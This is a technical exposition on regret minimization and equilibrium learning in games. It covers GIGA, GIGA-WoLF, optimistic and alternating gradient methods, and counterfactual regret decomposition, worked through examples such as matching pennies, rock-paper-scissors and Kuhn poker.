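Every correlated equilibrium is semicoarse, and every semicoarse correlated equilibrium is coarse. In one published example, the row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left, Middle or Right. The column player earns 1 for Left against Top or Right against Bottom, and 0 otherwise. Middle can take up half of the play in a coarse correlated equilibrium if the column player matches the row player perfectly in the other half. Replacing Middle with Left or Right at random would gain ½ on average each time, so Middle has probability zero in every semicoarse correlated equilibrium. For GIGA with Zinkevich's step size, the proximal bound limits Middle's average probability over 10,000 rounds to 4%.

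In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, coarse correlated equilibria can be far from any Nash equilibrium, but simulated gradient learners usually end up near a Nash equilibrium. Ahunbay and Bichler study the closely related case of firms that compete on price. If at least three firms share the lowest cost and profits are concave in price, every outcome of a semicoarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If profits are strictly concave, two such firms are enough.

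### Which rules gradient descent controls

Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet (2026), in *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, ask for which rules φ online gradient descent can control regret. The answer depends on the displacement x − φ(x). They call a rule exact-form if its displacement is the gradient of some function Ψ, the potential. For the rule that exchanges entries a and b, the displacement is d = x(a) − x(b) in entry a, −d in entry b and 0 elsewhere, which is the gradient of Ψ(x) = ½ (x(a) − x(b))². For a general symmetric linear rule φ(x) = Px + q, the potential is ½ x · (I − P)x − q · x, where I is the identity matrix. The idea builds on *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (Ahunbay, 2024), which studies small changes of strategy along gradient fields.

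Suppose that Ψ varies by at most B over the feasible set, and that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two points. With a fixed step, the regret against φ is at most

B/η + LηG²T,

and the best step makes this 2G√(LBT). For the exchange B is ½ and L is 2, so in the three-action example the bound is 346 after 10,000 rounds. The proof is the argument about d² with Ψ in its place. The requirement that φ(x) always be a valid strategy ensures that the projection does no harm.

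If the displacement is not a gradient, it can have circulation, meaning that its component in the direction of travel, summed round some closed loop of strategies, is not zero. (For a gradient the sum is always zero, because the potential returns to its starting value.) Soleymani and colleagues prove that an opponent can then steer online gradient descent round the loop repeatedly, and that the regret grows in proportion to T. The theorem assumes a sufficiently small fixed step, and they extend it to steps that shrink from one block of rounds to the next.

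Rock-paper-scissors shows how this happens with the one-way rule "whenever you would have played rock, play scissors". A learner with a step size of 0.01 starts at "always rock". The opponent plays paper for 100 rounds, which moves the learner to "always scissors". The opponent then plays rock for 100 rounds, which moves the learner to "always paper", and scissors for 100 rounds, which brings the learner back to "always rock". The table gives the learner's regret for each 300-round cycle.

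| Alternative | Regret over one tour |
|---|---|
| Any fixed action | 3 |
| Exchange the probabilities of rock and scissors | 3 |
| Play scissors whenever the learner would have played rock | 51.5 |

The one-way rule gains about 0.17 per round for as long as the opponent continues. A smaller step size η does not reduce this gain, because a tour takes 3/η rounds and the rule gains about 1/(2η) per tour, or about one sixth per round. The other two regrets per round shrink as η does.

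Correlated equilibrium requires that no player can gain from a one-way rule, so GIGA's regret guarantees cannot ensure it. The problem also arises in self-play. For games where at least two players have more than two actions, and for every linear rule outside their family, Ahunbay and Bichler construct payoffs for which gradient learners with vanishingly small steps follow a cycle on which a player has positive regret against that rule.

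Lazy projection keeps regret sublinear against a smaller class of rules than greedy projection does. The lazy player's running total can move in a loop outside the feasible set, and a rule that is exact-form as a function of the strategy may still have circulation as a function of the running total. Soleymani and colleagues give a symmetric linear rule on a square for which greedy projection has regret of order √T, but an opponent can force lazy projection's regret to grow linearly in T.

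### When the equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium

Soleymani and colleagues call a distribution a conservative correlated equilibrium if no player gains from any exact-form rule whose potential is smooth. In the games they consider, each player chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set, and each player's loss is convex in its own choice and jointly continuous in all players' choices. With no approximation error, the conservative correlated equilibria of these games are the same as the proximal correlated equilibria, from which no player gains by a proximal rule.

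Correlated equilibrium is more demanding, because it allows every rule. The notions coincide in two cases:

- The distribution has finite support, meaning that it puts all its probability on finitely many joint choices. This covers every finite game in which the mediator recommends pure actions.
- Every player chooses from an interval of numbers.

The interval case works because every smooth function of one variable is the derivative of another, so there are no loops with circulation. With two-dimensional choices, the notions can differ. Soleymani and colleagues construct a two-player game in which both players receive the same recommendation, drawn uniformly from a disk. A player can gain by deviating from the recommendation, but not with any exact-form rule.

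If a distribution has finite support, then for small enough α, a single proximal rule can move each point in the support a fraction α of the way towards any chosen target. When losses are convex and moving all the way would reduce the average loss, moving a fraction α of the way reduces it by at least α times as much. So if no proximal rule can reduce the average loss under such a distribution, no other rule can either.

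This is consistent with the tour of rock-paper-scissors, even though the learner there visits only 300 strategies, because the equivalence needs an error of exactly zero and GIGA with a fixed step leaves a small one. In the tour, the long-run regret per round against any proximal rule is at most 0.01. A proximal rule that covers a fraction α of the way gains 0.17α per round, so α can be at most about 0.06. The one-way rule's gain of 0.17 per round is therefore compatible with GIGA's guarantee. Smaller steps reduce the error, but they also put the strategies on the loop closer together, and α has to shrink too.

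In games with two actions per player, every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. If a player's actions are a and b, always playing a changes only the rounds in which the player would have played b, so it gains the same amount as the rule "whenever you would have played b, play a". Plain GIGA is therefore enough for the record of joint play to approach the set of correlated equilibria.

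## Why current strategies cycle, and changes that make them settle

The results on self-play so far concern average strategies and the record of joint play, but the current strategies can circle an equilibrium forever. This matters whenever a player has to act on its latest strategy. Bowling notes that a learner whose strategy cycles can play very poorly for long periods, offset by equally long periods of very good play. In games with several states, the value of a move depends on how the players will act later, so past payoffs are a poor guide to future ones when strategies keep changing.

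### Two players with two actions

With two actions each, the players' strategies form a point (α, β) in the unit square, where α is the probability that player 1 chooses its first action and β is the same for player 2. Let r_ij be player 1's payoff, and c_ij player 2's, when player 1 chooses action i and player 2 chooses action j. Singh and colleagues write the slopes that the players follow in IGA as

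player 1: uβ − (r_22 − r_12), with u = r_11 + r_22 − r_12 − r_21

player 2: u′α − (c_22 − c_21), with u′ = c_11 + c_22 − c_12 − c_21.

The number u measures how much player 2's choice affects the advantage of player 1's first action over its second. In matching pennies, u is 4 and u′ is −4, because player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ.

If u and u′ are not zero, both slopes vanish at a single point, the centre, where α = (c_22 − c_21)/u′ and β = (r_22 − r_12)/u. If the centre lies inside the square, it is a Nash equilibrium. Let a and b be the distances of α and β from their values at the centre. With vanishing steps, and as long as play stays inside the square,

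da/dt = u b and db/dt = u′ a.

The quantity u′a² − ub² stays constant along any such path, because its rate of change is 2u′a · ub − 2ub · u′a = 0. The shape of the path therefore depends on the sign of uu′.

When uu′ is zero, at least one player's slope does not depend on the other player's strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so u and u′ are both zero. Each player's probability of cooperating falls at a constant speed until it reaches zero. If only one of u and u′ is zero, the player whose slope is constant moves to one end of its range, and the other player's slope then becomes constant too.

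When uu′ is positive, the paths are hyperbolas that lead away from the centre, and play ends on the edge of the square. In the game where both players earn 1 for choosing the same letter, u and u′ are both 2, and each player moves towards the letter that the other favours. They end up choosing the same letter with certainty unless they start on the line a = −b, for example at (0.6, 0.4), in which case they move to the centre. Singh and colleagues' lemma for this case omits this exception, but their theorem still holds because the centre is also a Nash equilibrium.

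When uu′ is negative, the paths are ellipses around the centre. This cannot happen if the players share the same payoffs, because then u = u′. In a zero-sum game u′ = −u, so the ellipses are circles. If the centre lies inside the square, play on a small enough ellipse follows it forever. On a larger one, play runs into an edge, slides along it until the gradient points back into the square, and leaves on a smaller ellipse. Play ends up on the largest ellipse that fits inside the square, which in matching pennies is the circle of radius 0.5 that touches all four edges. If the centre lies on an edge or outside the square, the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium on the edge.

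On an ellipse, the strategies never converge, but the average payoffs do. Player 1's expected payoff equals its payoff at the centre plus kb + uab, where k is a constant. Over a full turn, a varies like a cosine and b like a sine, so b and ab average to zero and player 1's average payoff is the payoff at the centre. The same argument works for player 2. Together with the cases in which the strategies converge, this proves Singh and colleagues' theorem that average payoffs under IGA converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. They extend the theorem to finite steps that shrink over time, for example as 1/t^(2/3), but only sketch the proof.

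### The outward spiral with finite steps

In matching pennies, suppose both players use GIGA with step size η. When player 2 plays heads with probability ½ + b, heads earns player 1 an average of 2b and tails earns −2b. After each round,

a becomes a + 2ηb, and b becomes b − 2ηa.

The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

(a + 2ηb)² + (b − 2ηa)² = (1 + 4η²)(a² + b²).

Each step is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so it follows the tangent to the circle centred on the equilibrium through that point and ends outside the circle. With the same η, IGA takes steps twice as long, and each one multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 16η².

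With η = 0.1, GIGA multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.04 in each round. Players who start 0.1 from the equilibrium are 0.5 away after about 82 rounds. IGA's longer steps would take them that far in about 22. If they start at (0.6, 0.5), the 86th update is the first to leave the square, and the projection brings it back to the edge. The players then keep circling near the edge, completing a turn about every 32 rounds. Each player plays a single face with certainty for about three rounds in every 16. The duality gap of their current strategies stays above 1, while their average strategies over a full turn remain close to (0.5, 0.5).

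A smaller step size slows the spiral but cannot reverse it, because the factor is above 1 for every η. Only the projection can bring the players closer to the equilibrium. With Zinkevich's step size of 1/√t, the first steps are large, and players who start at (0.6, 0.5) reach the edge on the third update. As the steps shrink, their path approaches the circle of radius 0.5. With steps of 1/t^(2/3), the factors 1 + 4η_t² have a finite product, so the distance levels off but does not shrink.

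### GIGA-WoLF

Varying the step size can pull the spiral inwards. Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed the "win or learn fast" (WoLF) principle, under which a player takes short steps while it is winning and long steps while it is losing. In their method WoLF-IGA, a player is winning if its current strategy earns more than its equilibrium strategy would against the opponent's current strategy.

In matching pennies, player 1's advantage over its equilibrium strategy is 4ab, and its strategy moves in the direction of b. Player 1 is therefore winning exactly when its strategy moves away from the equilibrium, and losing when it moves back. If both players take steps twice as long when losing, as WoLF-IGA allows, their circular path becomes a chain of quarter-ellipses, each of which reduces the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of √2. Bowling and Veloso proved that WoLF-IGA's strategies converge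 in every game with two players and two actions each. But WoLF-IGA requires the equilibrium in advance, and it has no known regret guarantee.

Bowling removed both limitations with GIGA-WoLF. The player keeps two strategies: x_t, which it plays, and z_t, which it uses only for comparison. Writing P for the projection onto the simplex, each round has four steps:

1. Take an ordinary GIGA step from the played strategy: x̂ = P(x_t + η_t r_t).
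2. Take a step one third as long from the comparison strategy: z_{t+1} = P(z_t + η_t r_t / 3).
3. Compute δ, which is |z_{t+1} − z_t| divided by |z_{t+1} − x̂|, or 1 if that ratio is larger than 1.
4. Move the played strategy part of the way to the comparison strategy: x_{t+1} = x̂ + δ(z_{t+1} − x̂).

Suppose a learner in matching pennies plays heads with probability 0.7, its comparison strategy does so with probability 0.6, and η is 0.09. If the opponent plays tails, the learner is losing, because the comparison strategy would have done better. The first step takes the learner to 0.61 and the comparison strategy to 0.57, and the correction then moves the learner another 0.03, to 0.58. If the opponent plays heads, the learner is winning, and the first step takes it to 0.79 before the correction pulls it back to 0.76. The learner moves by 0.12 when losing and 0.06 when winning, or 4/3 and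 2/3 of the ordinary step of 0.09.

The correction never exceeds the distance that z has just moved, so x_{t+1} is no further from z_{t+1} than x̂ is from z_t. The one-round inequality from GIGA's regret proof therefore holds with z_t as the benchmark, and the player's regret against the moving strategy z is at most GIGA's bound. Since z itself follows GIGA, its regret against any fixed action is bounded too. Bowling adds the two bounds and, for η_t = 1/√t, states

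R_T ≤ 2√T + n r_max² (2√T − 1).

This bound is twice GIGA's, but the proof bounds the regret of z with GIGA's result for full-length steps, although z's steps are a third as long. Correcting for this gives 4√T + (4/3) n r_max² (√T − ½), under which GIGA-WoLF is still no-regret. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, the corrected bound is 665 instead of 598 for two actions, and 798 instead of 797 for three.

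Bowling proved that if one player uses GIGA-WoLF and the other uses GIGA in a game with two actions each, their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The proof follows the strategies' path as the step size goes to zero, half a turn at a time, and shows that within a finite number of half-turns the distance to the equilibrium shrinks to at most 1/√3 (about 58%) of what it was. The theorem does not cover two GIGA-WoLF players, because the proof would have to handle an impractical number of cases.

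In the experiments, the learners estimated payoffs from their own actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategies of two GIGA players cycled around the equilibrium, while those of two GIGA-WoLF players spiralled into it. When GIGA-WoLF played GIGA, the strategies also spiralled inwards, though apparently more slowly, and GIGA-WoLF won more than it lost for much of the million rounds. This advantage has to fade, since GIGA's regret per round goes to zero. GIGA-WoLF also converged, unlike GIGA, in a version of the Blotto game where one player has four actions and the other has five.

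Neither method settled in Shapley's game, which is rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win and 0 for a tie or a loss. The only equilibrium has both players mix uniformly, which earns each of them one third per round. Two GIGA-WoLF players earned more than that on average, because their cycles avoided many of the ties that are bad for both. Bowling points out that both players had negative regret, so convergence would have lowered both players' payoffs. (The example also shows that the theorem of Singh and colleagues does not extend to three actions.)

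Bowling therefore proposed a criterion, negative non-convergence regret, that combines regret and convergence. A method meets it if it is no-regret and, in every case, either its regret per round is negative or its expected payoff converges. Two players in a zero-sum game cannot both have negative regret, so Bowling argues that two such methods playing each other would have to converge to a Nash equilibrium. He left open whether GIGA-WoLF meets the criterion.

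The gradient method in Abdallah and Lesser's *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics* (2014) did converge in experiments on Shapley's game, although each player saw only its own payoffs. Abdallah and Lesser could not solve the method's equations of motion symbolically, so they solved them numerically. If Bowling's observation holds in general, players who settle in this game earn less than they would by cycling.

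### A larger comparison of learners

Bowling's experiments involved a handful of games and two closely related methods. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) compared 11 methods, including GIGA-WoLF, on 600 games with two to ten actions per player. Every method played every other method and itself, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 10,000. They scaled all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

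Q-learning, a single-learner method that treats the opponent as part of its environment, had the highest average payoff, 0.714. A gradient method that uses the equilibrium payoffs to set its step size earned 0.710, which was not significantly lower. Both did significantly better than all the other methods, including GIGA-WoLF. Q-learning also had the lowest average regret, 0.008 per round, although it has no regret guarantee. The three gradient methods had the next lowest regret, and GIGA-WoLF had the highest of the three. GIGA-WoLF was also the method least likely to settle on fixed frequencies of play, though it did so in 87% of its matches.

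Overall, every method tended to earn more when its regret was lower. The main exception was the traveller's dilemma, where all but one of the methods earned more when their regret was higher. The only equilibrium of that game is one of its worst outcomes.

The results reflect one set of step sizes more than GIGA-WoLF itself. Zawadzki and colleagues used Bowling's published schedule, which he had chosen to draw smooth curves over a million rounds. Its steps start at 0.0001 and shrink. Suppose one of two actions always earns 0.1 more than the other. Even with exact payoffs, a GIGA-WoLF learner that starts at (0.5, 0.5) would raise the probability of the better action only to about 0.64 in the first 90,000 rounds, so the analysis would begin long before the learner had finished learning. The learners in the study also estimated their payoffs, so Bowling's theorems do not cover them. The researchers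 ran each match only once, which suits averages over many games but reveals little about any single pairing.

### Optimistic steps

Bowling suspected that WoLF-IGA was a limited variant of the extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976. In that method, each player works out what the payoffs will be after everyone's next step, and uses those payoffs for its actual step. Optimistic gradient ascent avoids this look-ahead by predicting that the next payoff vector will equal the latest one. The player keeps a second strategy z, which starts at x_1, and after round t computes

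z_{t+1} = P(z_t + η r_t)

x_{t+1} = P(z_{t+1} + η r_t).

It plays x and uses z only as the starting point for the next step. When the projection changes nothing, x_{t+1} equals x_t + η(2r_t − r_{t−1}). The player therefore steps along the latest payoffs plus their change since the previous round, to anticipate how the opponent is moving.

In matching pennies this turns the spiral inwards. After the first few rounds, the squared distance to the equilibrium changes by a factor of

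(1 + √(1 − 16η²)) / 2

per round, which is about 1 − 4η² for small η. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.958, and the distance falls to a tenth of its value in about 108 rounds.

A convergence rate for current strategies is useful only if it holds at every round. Cai and colleagues, in the 2025 paper that extended the duality-gap equality to networks of players, point out that a method can trivially achieve a good rate at round T alone by running any no-regret learner for T − 1 rounds and then playing its average strategy. They report that the current strategies of optimistic gradient ascent approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games at a rate of 1/√T that holds at every round, and that this is the best possible rate for the method in general. Convergence can be exponential in particular games, such as matching pennies, at a speed that depends on the game.

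A further change, anchoring, adds to each step a pull towards the starting strategy, with a weight that shrinks like 1/t. This improves the rate to 1/T, the best possible for methods that use only gradients, though the factor in front of 1/T grows as a power of the number of actions. Optimism helps Hedge less. Optimistic Hedge counts the latest payoff vector twice, and its average strategies have an error of order (ln n)/T, but its current strategies can take arbitrarily long to converge.

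Optimistic steps keep the guarantee against arbitrary opponents if the step size is right. The regret proof goes through with the overshoot term η|r_t|²/2 replaced by η|r_t − r_{t−1}|²/2, so

R_T ≤ D²/(2η) + (η/2)(|r_1 − r_0|² + … + |r_T − r_{T−1}|²), with r_0 = 0.

The bound is small when the opponent's strategy changes slowly. The payoff vector can change by at most 2G in one round, so a step size of D/(2G√T) limits the regret to 2DG√T, which is twice the bound for GIGA.

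The constant step sizes that give fast convergence in self-play can make regret grow linearly against other opponents. In matching pennies, against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails, an optimistic learner with η = 0.1 loses 0.3 per round on average because its prediction is wrong every time, compared with 0.1 for GIGA. Yang Cai and Weiqiang Zheng introduced the anchored version in 2023 and call it doubly optimal because, with a suitable step size, it also keeps regret of order √T against any opponent.

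Adaptive step sizes can provide both guarantees for average strategies. Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*, set the step size of optimistic Hedge according to how much the payoff vectors have changed so far. When both players in a zero-sum game use the method, their total regret stays below a constant proportional to the payoff range, which the players need not know in advance. If an opponent departs from the method, the regret grows only with the square root of the total departure.

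### Alternating updates

In GIGA, both players update at the same time, each in response to the other's previous strategy. Under alternation, player 1 updates first and player 2 responds to the new strategy. In matching pennies the rule becomes

a′ = a + 2ηb, and then b′ = b − 2ηa′.

Only the second step differs, using a′ in place of a. Substituting the rule into a² + b² + 2ηab shows that this quantity never changes. For η below 1, the players therefore stay on a closed ellipse as long as it fits inside the square. The next table compares the three rules, starting from (0.6, 0.5) with η = 0.1.

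| Rounds | GIGA: distance from equilibrium | Alternating GIGA | Optimistic steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.070 |
| 40 | 0.219 | 0.099 | 0.046 |
| 80 | 0.480 | 0.103 | 0.019 |

Alternation stops the outward spiral, but the current strategies still do not settle. It makes the averages converge faster, and developers of superhuman poker programs have used it for that purpose.

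Tao and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games*, give the best rate for this kind of play. When players take turns, each strategy faces two opposing strategies: the one it responded to and the one that responds to it. Alternating regret therefore counts the payoff of x_t against both r_{t−1} and r_t, and compares the total with that of the best fixed action. The learner already knows r_{t−1} when it chooses x_t, and Tao and Zheng's version of Hedge uses this. For payoffs between −1 and 1, it first computes weights

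p(a) proportional to exp(S(a)/8 − (r_{t−1}(a) − θ)²/32).

Here S(a) counts action a's latest payoff once and all its earlier payoffs twice, and θ is the average of r_{t−1} under the weights p themselves. The learner then plays

x_t(a) = p(a) [1 + (r_{t−1}(a) − θ)/2],

which favours actions that have just done better than average. Alternating regret never exceeds 8 ln n, or 8.8 for three actions, however long the game lasts, and no method can guarantee less than about 2 ln n.

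In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium at a rate of (ln n)/T. In other two-player games, the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria at the same rate, provided it includes both the (x_t, y_t) and the (x_{t+1}, y_t) pairs. The rates of earlier methods for general two-player games had extra logarithmic factors in T. Tao and Zheng's rate does not apply to current strategies.

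Whether alternation keeps the guarantee against arbitrary opponents depends on the method. A GIGA player who takes turns still follows GIGA's rule, so it keeps GIGA's regret bound, which holds for any sequence of payoffs. Tao and Zheng's rule bounds only alternating regret, which can be small while ordinary regret is large. If the opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails, the two payoffs that count for each strategy cancel, so alternating regret stays close to zero. But the learner keeps favouring the face that has just won, and its ordinary regret grows by about 0.49 per round.

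### Playing the average

If average strategies converge, players can make them their current strategies. The difficulty is that the payoffs then change too, because each player now faces the others' averages instead of the strategies that the learning method expects. Cai and colleagues found a simple way to recover the missing payoffs. In their reduction, every player runs some learning method privately, and in round t it

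1. gets the next strategy x_t from the private method;
2. plays the average x̄_t of x_1, …, x_t, and observes the payoff vector r̄_t;
3. computes r_t = t r̄_t − (r_1 + … + r_{t−1});
4. passes r_t to the private method as if it had played x_t.

The third step works when a player's payoffs are linear in the strategies of the others. The payoff vector against an average of t strategies is then the average of the t payoff vectors. Multiplying this average by t gives the sum of the vectors, and subtracting the earlier t − 1 vectors leaves the latest one.

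Suppose player 2's private method in matching pennies outputs a probability of heads of 0.5 and then 0.3. Player 2 plays 0.5 and then 0.4, the average of the two. Player 1 observes the payoff vectors (0, 0) and then (−0.2, 0.2), and computes 2 × (−0.2, 0.2) − (0, 0) = (−0.4, 0.4), which is the payoff vector against 0.3. The private methods therefore behave exactly as they would in ordinary self-play, and the players' current strategies are the averages of the private methods' outputs.

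Any rate for average strategies now also applies to current strategies. With GIGA as the private method and Zinkevich's step size, the current strategies in rock-paper-scissors have a duality gap of at most 0.08 after 10,000 rounds, the same bound as for GIGA's averages. With optimistic Hedge, the error is of order (ln n)/T at every round T, which Cai and colleagues describe as the fastest known rate for current strategies. In rock-paper-scissors their bound is about 8.8/T, so it reaches 0.08 after about 110 rounds. The error bound for optimistic Hedge also grows much more slowly with the number of actions than the bound for anchored gradient steps.

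The reduction covers two-player games and networks of two-player games, but not games with curved payoffs, though optimistic gradient steps still converge in many of those. The reduction can also work when players see only the payoff of the action they drew. Each player holds its strategy fixed for longer and longer blocks while it estimates the payoff vector, and the error shrinks like T^(−1/5), apart from logarithmic factors. The previous best guarantee for players who do not communicate was T^(−1/6) in expectation and T^(−1/8) with high probability.

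Used without modification, the reduction loses the guarantee against arbitrary opponents. The vectors the player computes always add up to t r̄_t, so the private method's running total depends only on the latest round. This total is misleading if the opponent isn't playing averages. Suppose action A earns 0.1 more than action B for two rounds, B earns 1 more than A in the third, and the pattern repeats. Always playing B is best, but optimistic Hedge, given the computed vectors, ends up choosing A in two rounds out of three. The player's average strategy therefore approaches (2/3, 1/3), and its regret grows by about 0.18 per round.

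Cai and colleagues restore the guarantee by having each player track its own regret, which stays within a bound of order ln T as long as everyone uses the method. If a player's regret exceeds that bound, someone has departed from the method, and the player switches permanently to a standard no-regret learner, such as GIGA. Its total regret is then of order √T against any opponent.

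## One learner at each decision point of a sequential game

GIGA as described so far makes one choice per round. In a hand of poker, a player may act several times and learns more as cards and bets appear. GIGA can handle such games with a separate copy for each situation in which the player may have to act. If each copy receives the right payoff vector, low regret in every copy gives low regret in the whole game.

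### Why not one large simplex

A player could turn a sequential game into the kind of repeated game studied so far by treating each complete plan as a single action. A complete plan fixes an action for every situation the player might face.

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is a small example of a sequential game. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player pays 1 into the pot and receives one card. Player 1 checks or bets 1. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds or calls. If player 1 checks, player 2 either checks, which ends the hand, or bets 1, and player 1 then folds or calls. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot. Player 1 can face six situations, two for each card, and has two actions in each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 plans.

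The number of plans doubles with each additional situation of this kind, so 100 situations give about 10³⁰ plans. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues solved a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em with about 57 million situations (*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*). No computer could store a vector with one entry per plan for such a game, let alone project it onto a simplex.

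A more compact description, the sequence form, has one entry for each action in each situation. The entry is the product of the player's own probabilities for that action and for all the player's earlier actions leading to it. The player's expected payoff is linear in this vector, and the set of valid vectors is convex, so online gradient descent applies directly. But the set is no longer a simplex, and projecting onto it means solving a quadratic programme in every round. Gordon's earlier algorithms for sequential games required this step, and Zinkevich and colleagues designed their method to avoid it. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games*, add that splitting the problem into local ones has worked much better in practice than working on the whole set.

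### Decision points and counterfactual values

A decision point is everything a player knows when it must act. Game theorists call it an information set, because it groups the game states that the player cannot tell apart. In Kuhn poker, when player 1 holds the queen, has checked and faces a bet, its information set contains two states, one where the opponent holds the king and one where it holds the jack. Player 1 must choose each action with the same probability in both.

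The method assumes perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets its own past actions or observations. Only one sequence of a player's own actions and observations then leads to each of its decision points, so these points form a tree.

The reach probability of a decision point is the probability that play arrives there. It is the product of two parts: the player's own part, which is the product of the probabilities of its own earlier actions, and everyone else's part, which covers the opponents and the deal. For example, consider the point in Kuhn poker where player 1 has checked a queen and faces a bet. Suppose the opponent always bets the king after a check and bets the jack half of the time. When player 1 holds the queen, the opponent holds either the king or the jack, and each of these deals has probability 1/6. Everyone else's part is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/4. The player's own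 part is the probability that it checks a queen.

The counterfactual value of an action weights each outcome by everyone else's part of the reach probability and leaves out the player's own part. A call costs the player 2 against the king and wins 2 against the jack, and a fold costs 1 against either card. The values are

call: 1/6 × (−2) + 1/12 × 2 = −1/6

fold: (1/6 + 1/12) × (−1) = −1/4.

Zinkevich and colleagues first average the payoffs, assuming the player has played to reach the decision point, and then multiply the resulting regrets by everyone else's reach probability.

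At earlier decision points, the value of an action also depends on what the player does later. Let r_t(j, a) be the counterfactual value of action a at decision point j in round t. Let u_t(j, a) be the part that comes from hands that end before the player acts again. Then

r_t(j, a) = u_t(j, a) + the sum of v_t(k) over the decision points k that can come next,

where v_t(k) is the value of point k under the player's current strategy there, x_t,k · r_t(k). A program therefore starts at the last decisions and works back to the first, and one pass gives every copy its payoff vector.

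### One update in Kuhn poker

Suppose the copy that decides whether to call with the queen starts at (1/2, 1/2), in the order (call, fold), and uses a step size of 1. The gradient step gives

y = (1/2 − 1/6, 1/2 − 1/4) = (1/3, 1/4).

These entries sum to 7/12, so the threshold is τ = (7/12 − 1)/2 = −5/24, and subtracting it gives (13/24, 11/24). The calling probability rises from 0.5 to 0.542. If the opponent's strategy never changes, this probability rises by 1/24 in every round and reaches 1 after 12 rounds.

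The copy that decides whether to check or bet with the queen learns from the same pass. If the opponent calls a bet with the king and folds the jack, betting is worth 1/6 × (−2) + 1/6 × 1 = −1/6. Checking earns 1/12 from the hands in which the opponent checks the jack and −5/24 from facing a bet at (1/2, 1/2), for a total of −1/8. Checking is better by 1/24, so a step of 1 raises the probability of checking from 0.5 to 0.521.

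If the opponent bluffs by betting the jack with probability q, calling is worth −1/3 + q/3 and folding is worth −1/6 − q/6. When q = 1/3, both entries of the payoff vector are −2/9, so the update leaves the strategy unchanged. The player moves towards calling when q is higher and towards folding when it is lower. Player 2 bluffs with the jack with this same probability of 1/3 in every Nash equilibrium of the game.

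### From local regrets to total regret

Let z be a fixed strategy for the whole game, which serves as the benchmark, and let w_t(j) be the value of decision point j if the player followed z from there on. At j, the benchmark can gain over the player in two ways, by choosing differently at j itself and by playing differently afterwards. Substituting the formula for r_t(j, a) separates them:

w_t(j) − v_t(j) = r_t(j) · (z_j − x_t,j) + the sum over a of z_j(a) × the gains w_t(k) − v_t(k) at the points k that follow a.

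The same equation applies to each gain on the right, and substituting it repeatedly down the tree multiplies each local term by the benchmark's probabilities along the way. The result is exact:

gain of z in round t = the sum over all decision points j of π_z(j) × r_t(j) · (z_j − x_t,j),

where π_z(j) is the benchmark's own part of the reach probability of j. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Equivalence Analysis between Counterfactual Regret Minimization and Online Mirror Descent*, state this identity as a lemma. Summed over the rounds, each local term is at most the regret R_j of the copy at j, so

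R_T ≤ max over z of the sum over j of π_z(j) R_j.

Every π_z(j) is at most 1, so total regret is also at most the sum of the positive local regrets. Zinkevich and colleagues first proved the bound in this form.

The identity holds in the Kuhn example. With the queen, the player checks or bets with probability 1/2 each, and calls or folds with probability 1/2 each when it faces a bet after checking. Its hands with the queen contribute −7/48 to its expected payoff. The benchmark "check, then call" would contribute 1/12 − 1/6 = −4/48, a gain of 3/48. Checking beats the player's mixture by 1/48 at the opening decision, and calling beats it by 2/48 at the reply. The benchmark's own probability of reaching the reply is 1, so the weighted gains also sum to 3/48. If we used the player's own checking probability of 1/2 instead, the sum would be only 2/48.

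This is why the counterfactual value leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the decision point. A player who hardly ever checks the queen loses little by replying badly afterwards, but a benchmark that always checks would lose a lot by the same reply. The copy at that point must therefore learn at full speed even when the player rarely gets there. Policy-gradient methods, covered in the next section, include this probability or handle it in other ways.

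The identity can also be used to test a program. For any randomly chosen player, opponent and benchmark strategies, the two sides should agree up to rounding error. If they don't, the usual causes are a wrong reach probability or a branch that the backward pass missed.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm proved the same bound when the player also incurs a convex loss at each decision point, such as a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. The copy at j then receives the convex loss at j minus the linear term r_t(j) · x. The recursion still works because the contribution from later decisions is still linear in the probabilities at j. Only the local learner needs the losses to be convex. The result also allows the strategies at each point to be restricted, for example by requiring a minimum probability for every action.

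### The bound with GIGA at every point

Let c_j be an upper limit on everyone else's part of the reach probability of j, and suppose the hand's final payoffs lie between −r_max and r_max. The counterfactual values at j then lie between −c_j r_max and c_j r_max. With n_j actions, a uniform start and the tuned fixed step, GIGA's regret at j is at most c_j r_max √((n_j − 1)T). The decomposition gives

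R_T ≤ r_max √T × max over z of the sum over j of π_z(j) c_j √(n_j − 1).

For player 1 in Kuhn poker, r_max is 2, there are two actions at each of six points, and c_j is 1/3, the probability of holding the card in question. A benchmark that always checks reaches all six points with its own part equal to 1. The bound is 2√T × 6 × 1/3 = 4√T, which is 400 after 10,000 hands, or 0.04 per hand. One GIGA learner on the simplex of 64 plans would have a bound of 2√(63T), or about 1,590. (Merging the plans that never play differently leaves 27 plans and a bound of 1,020.)

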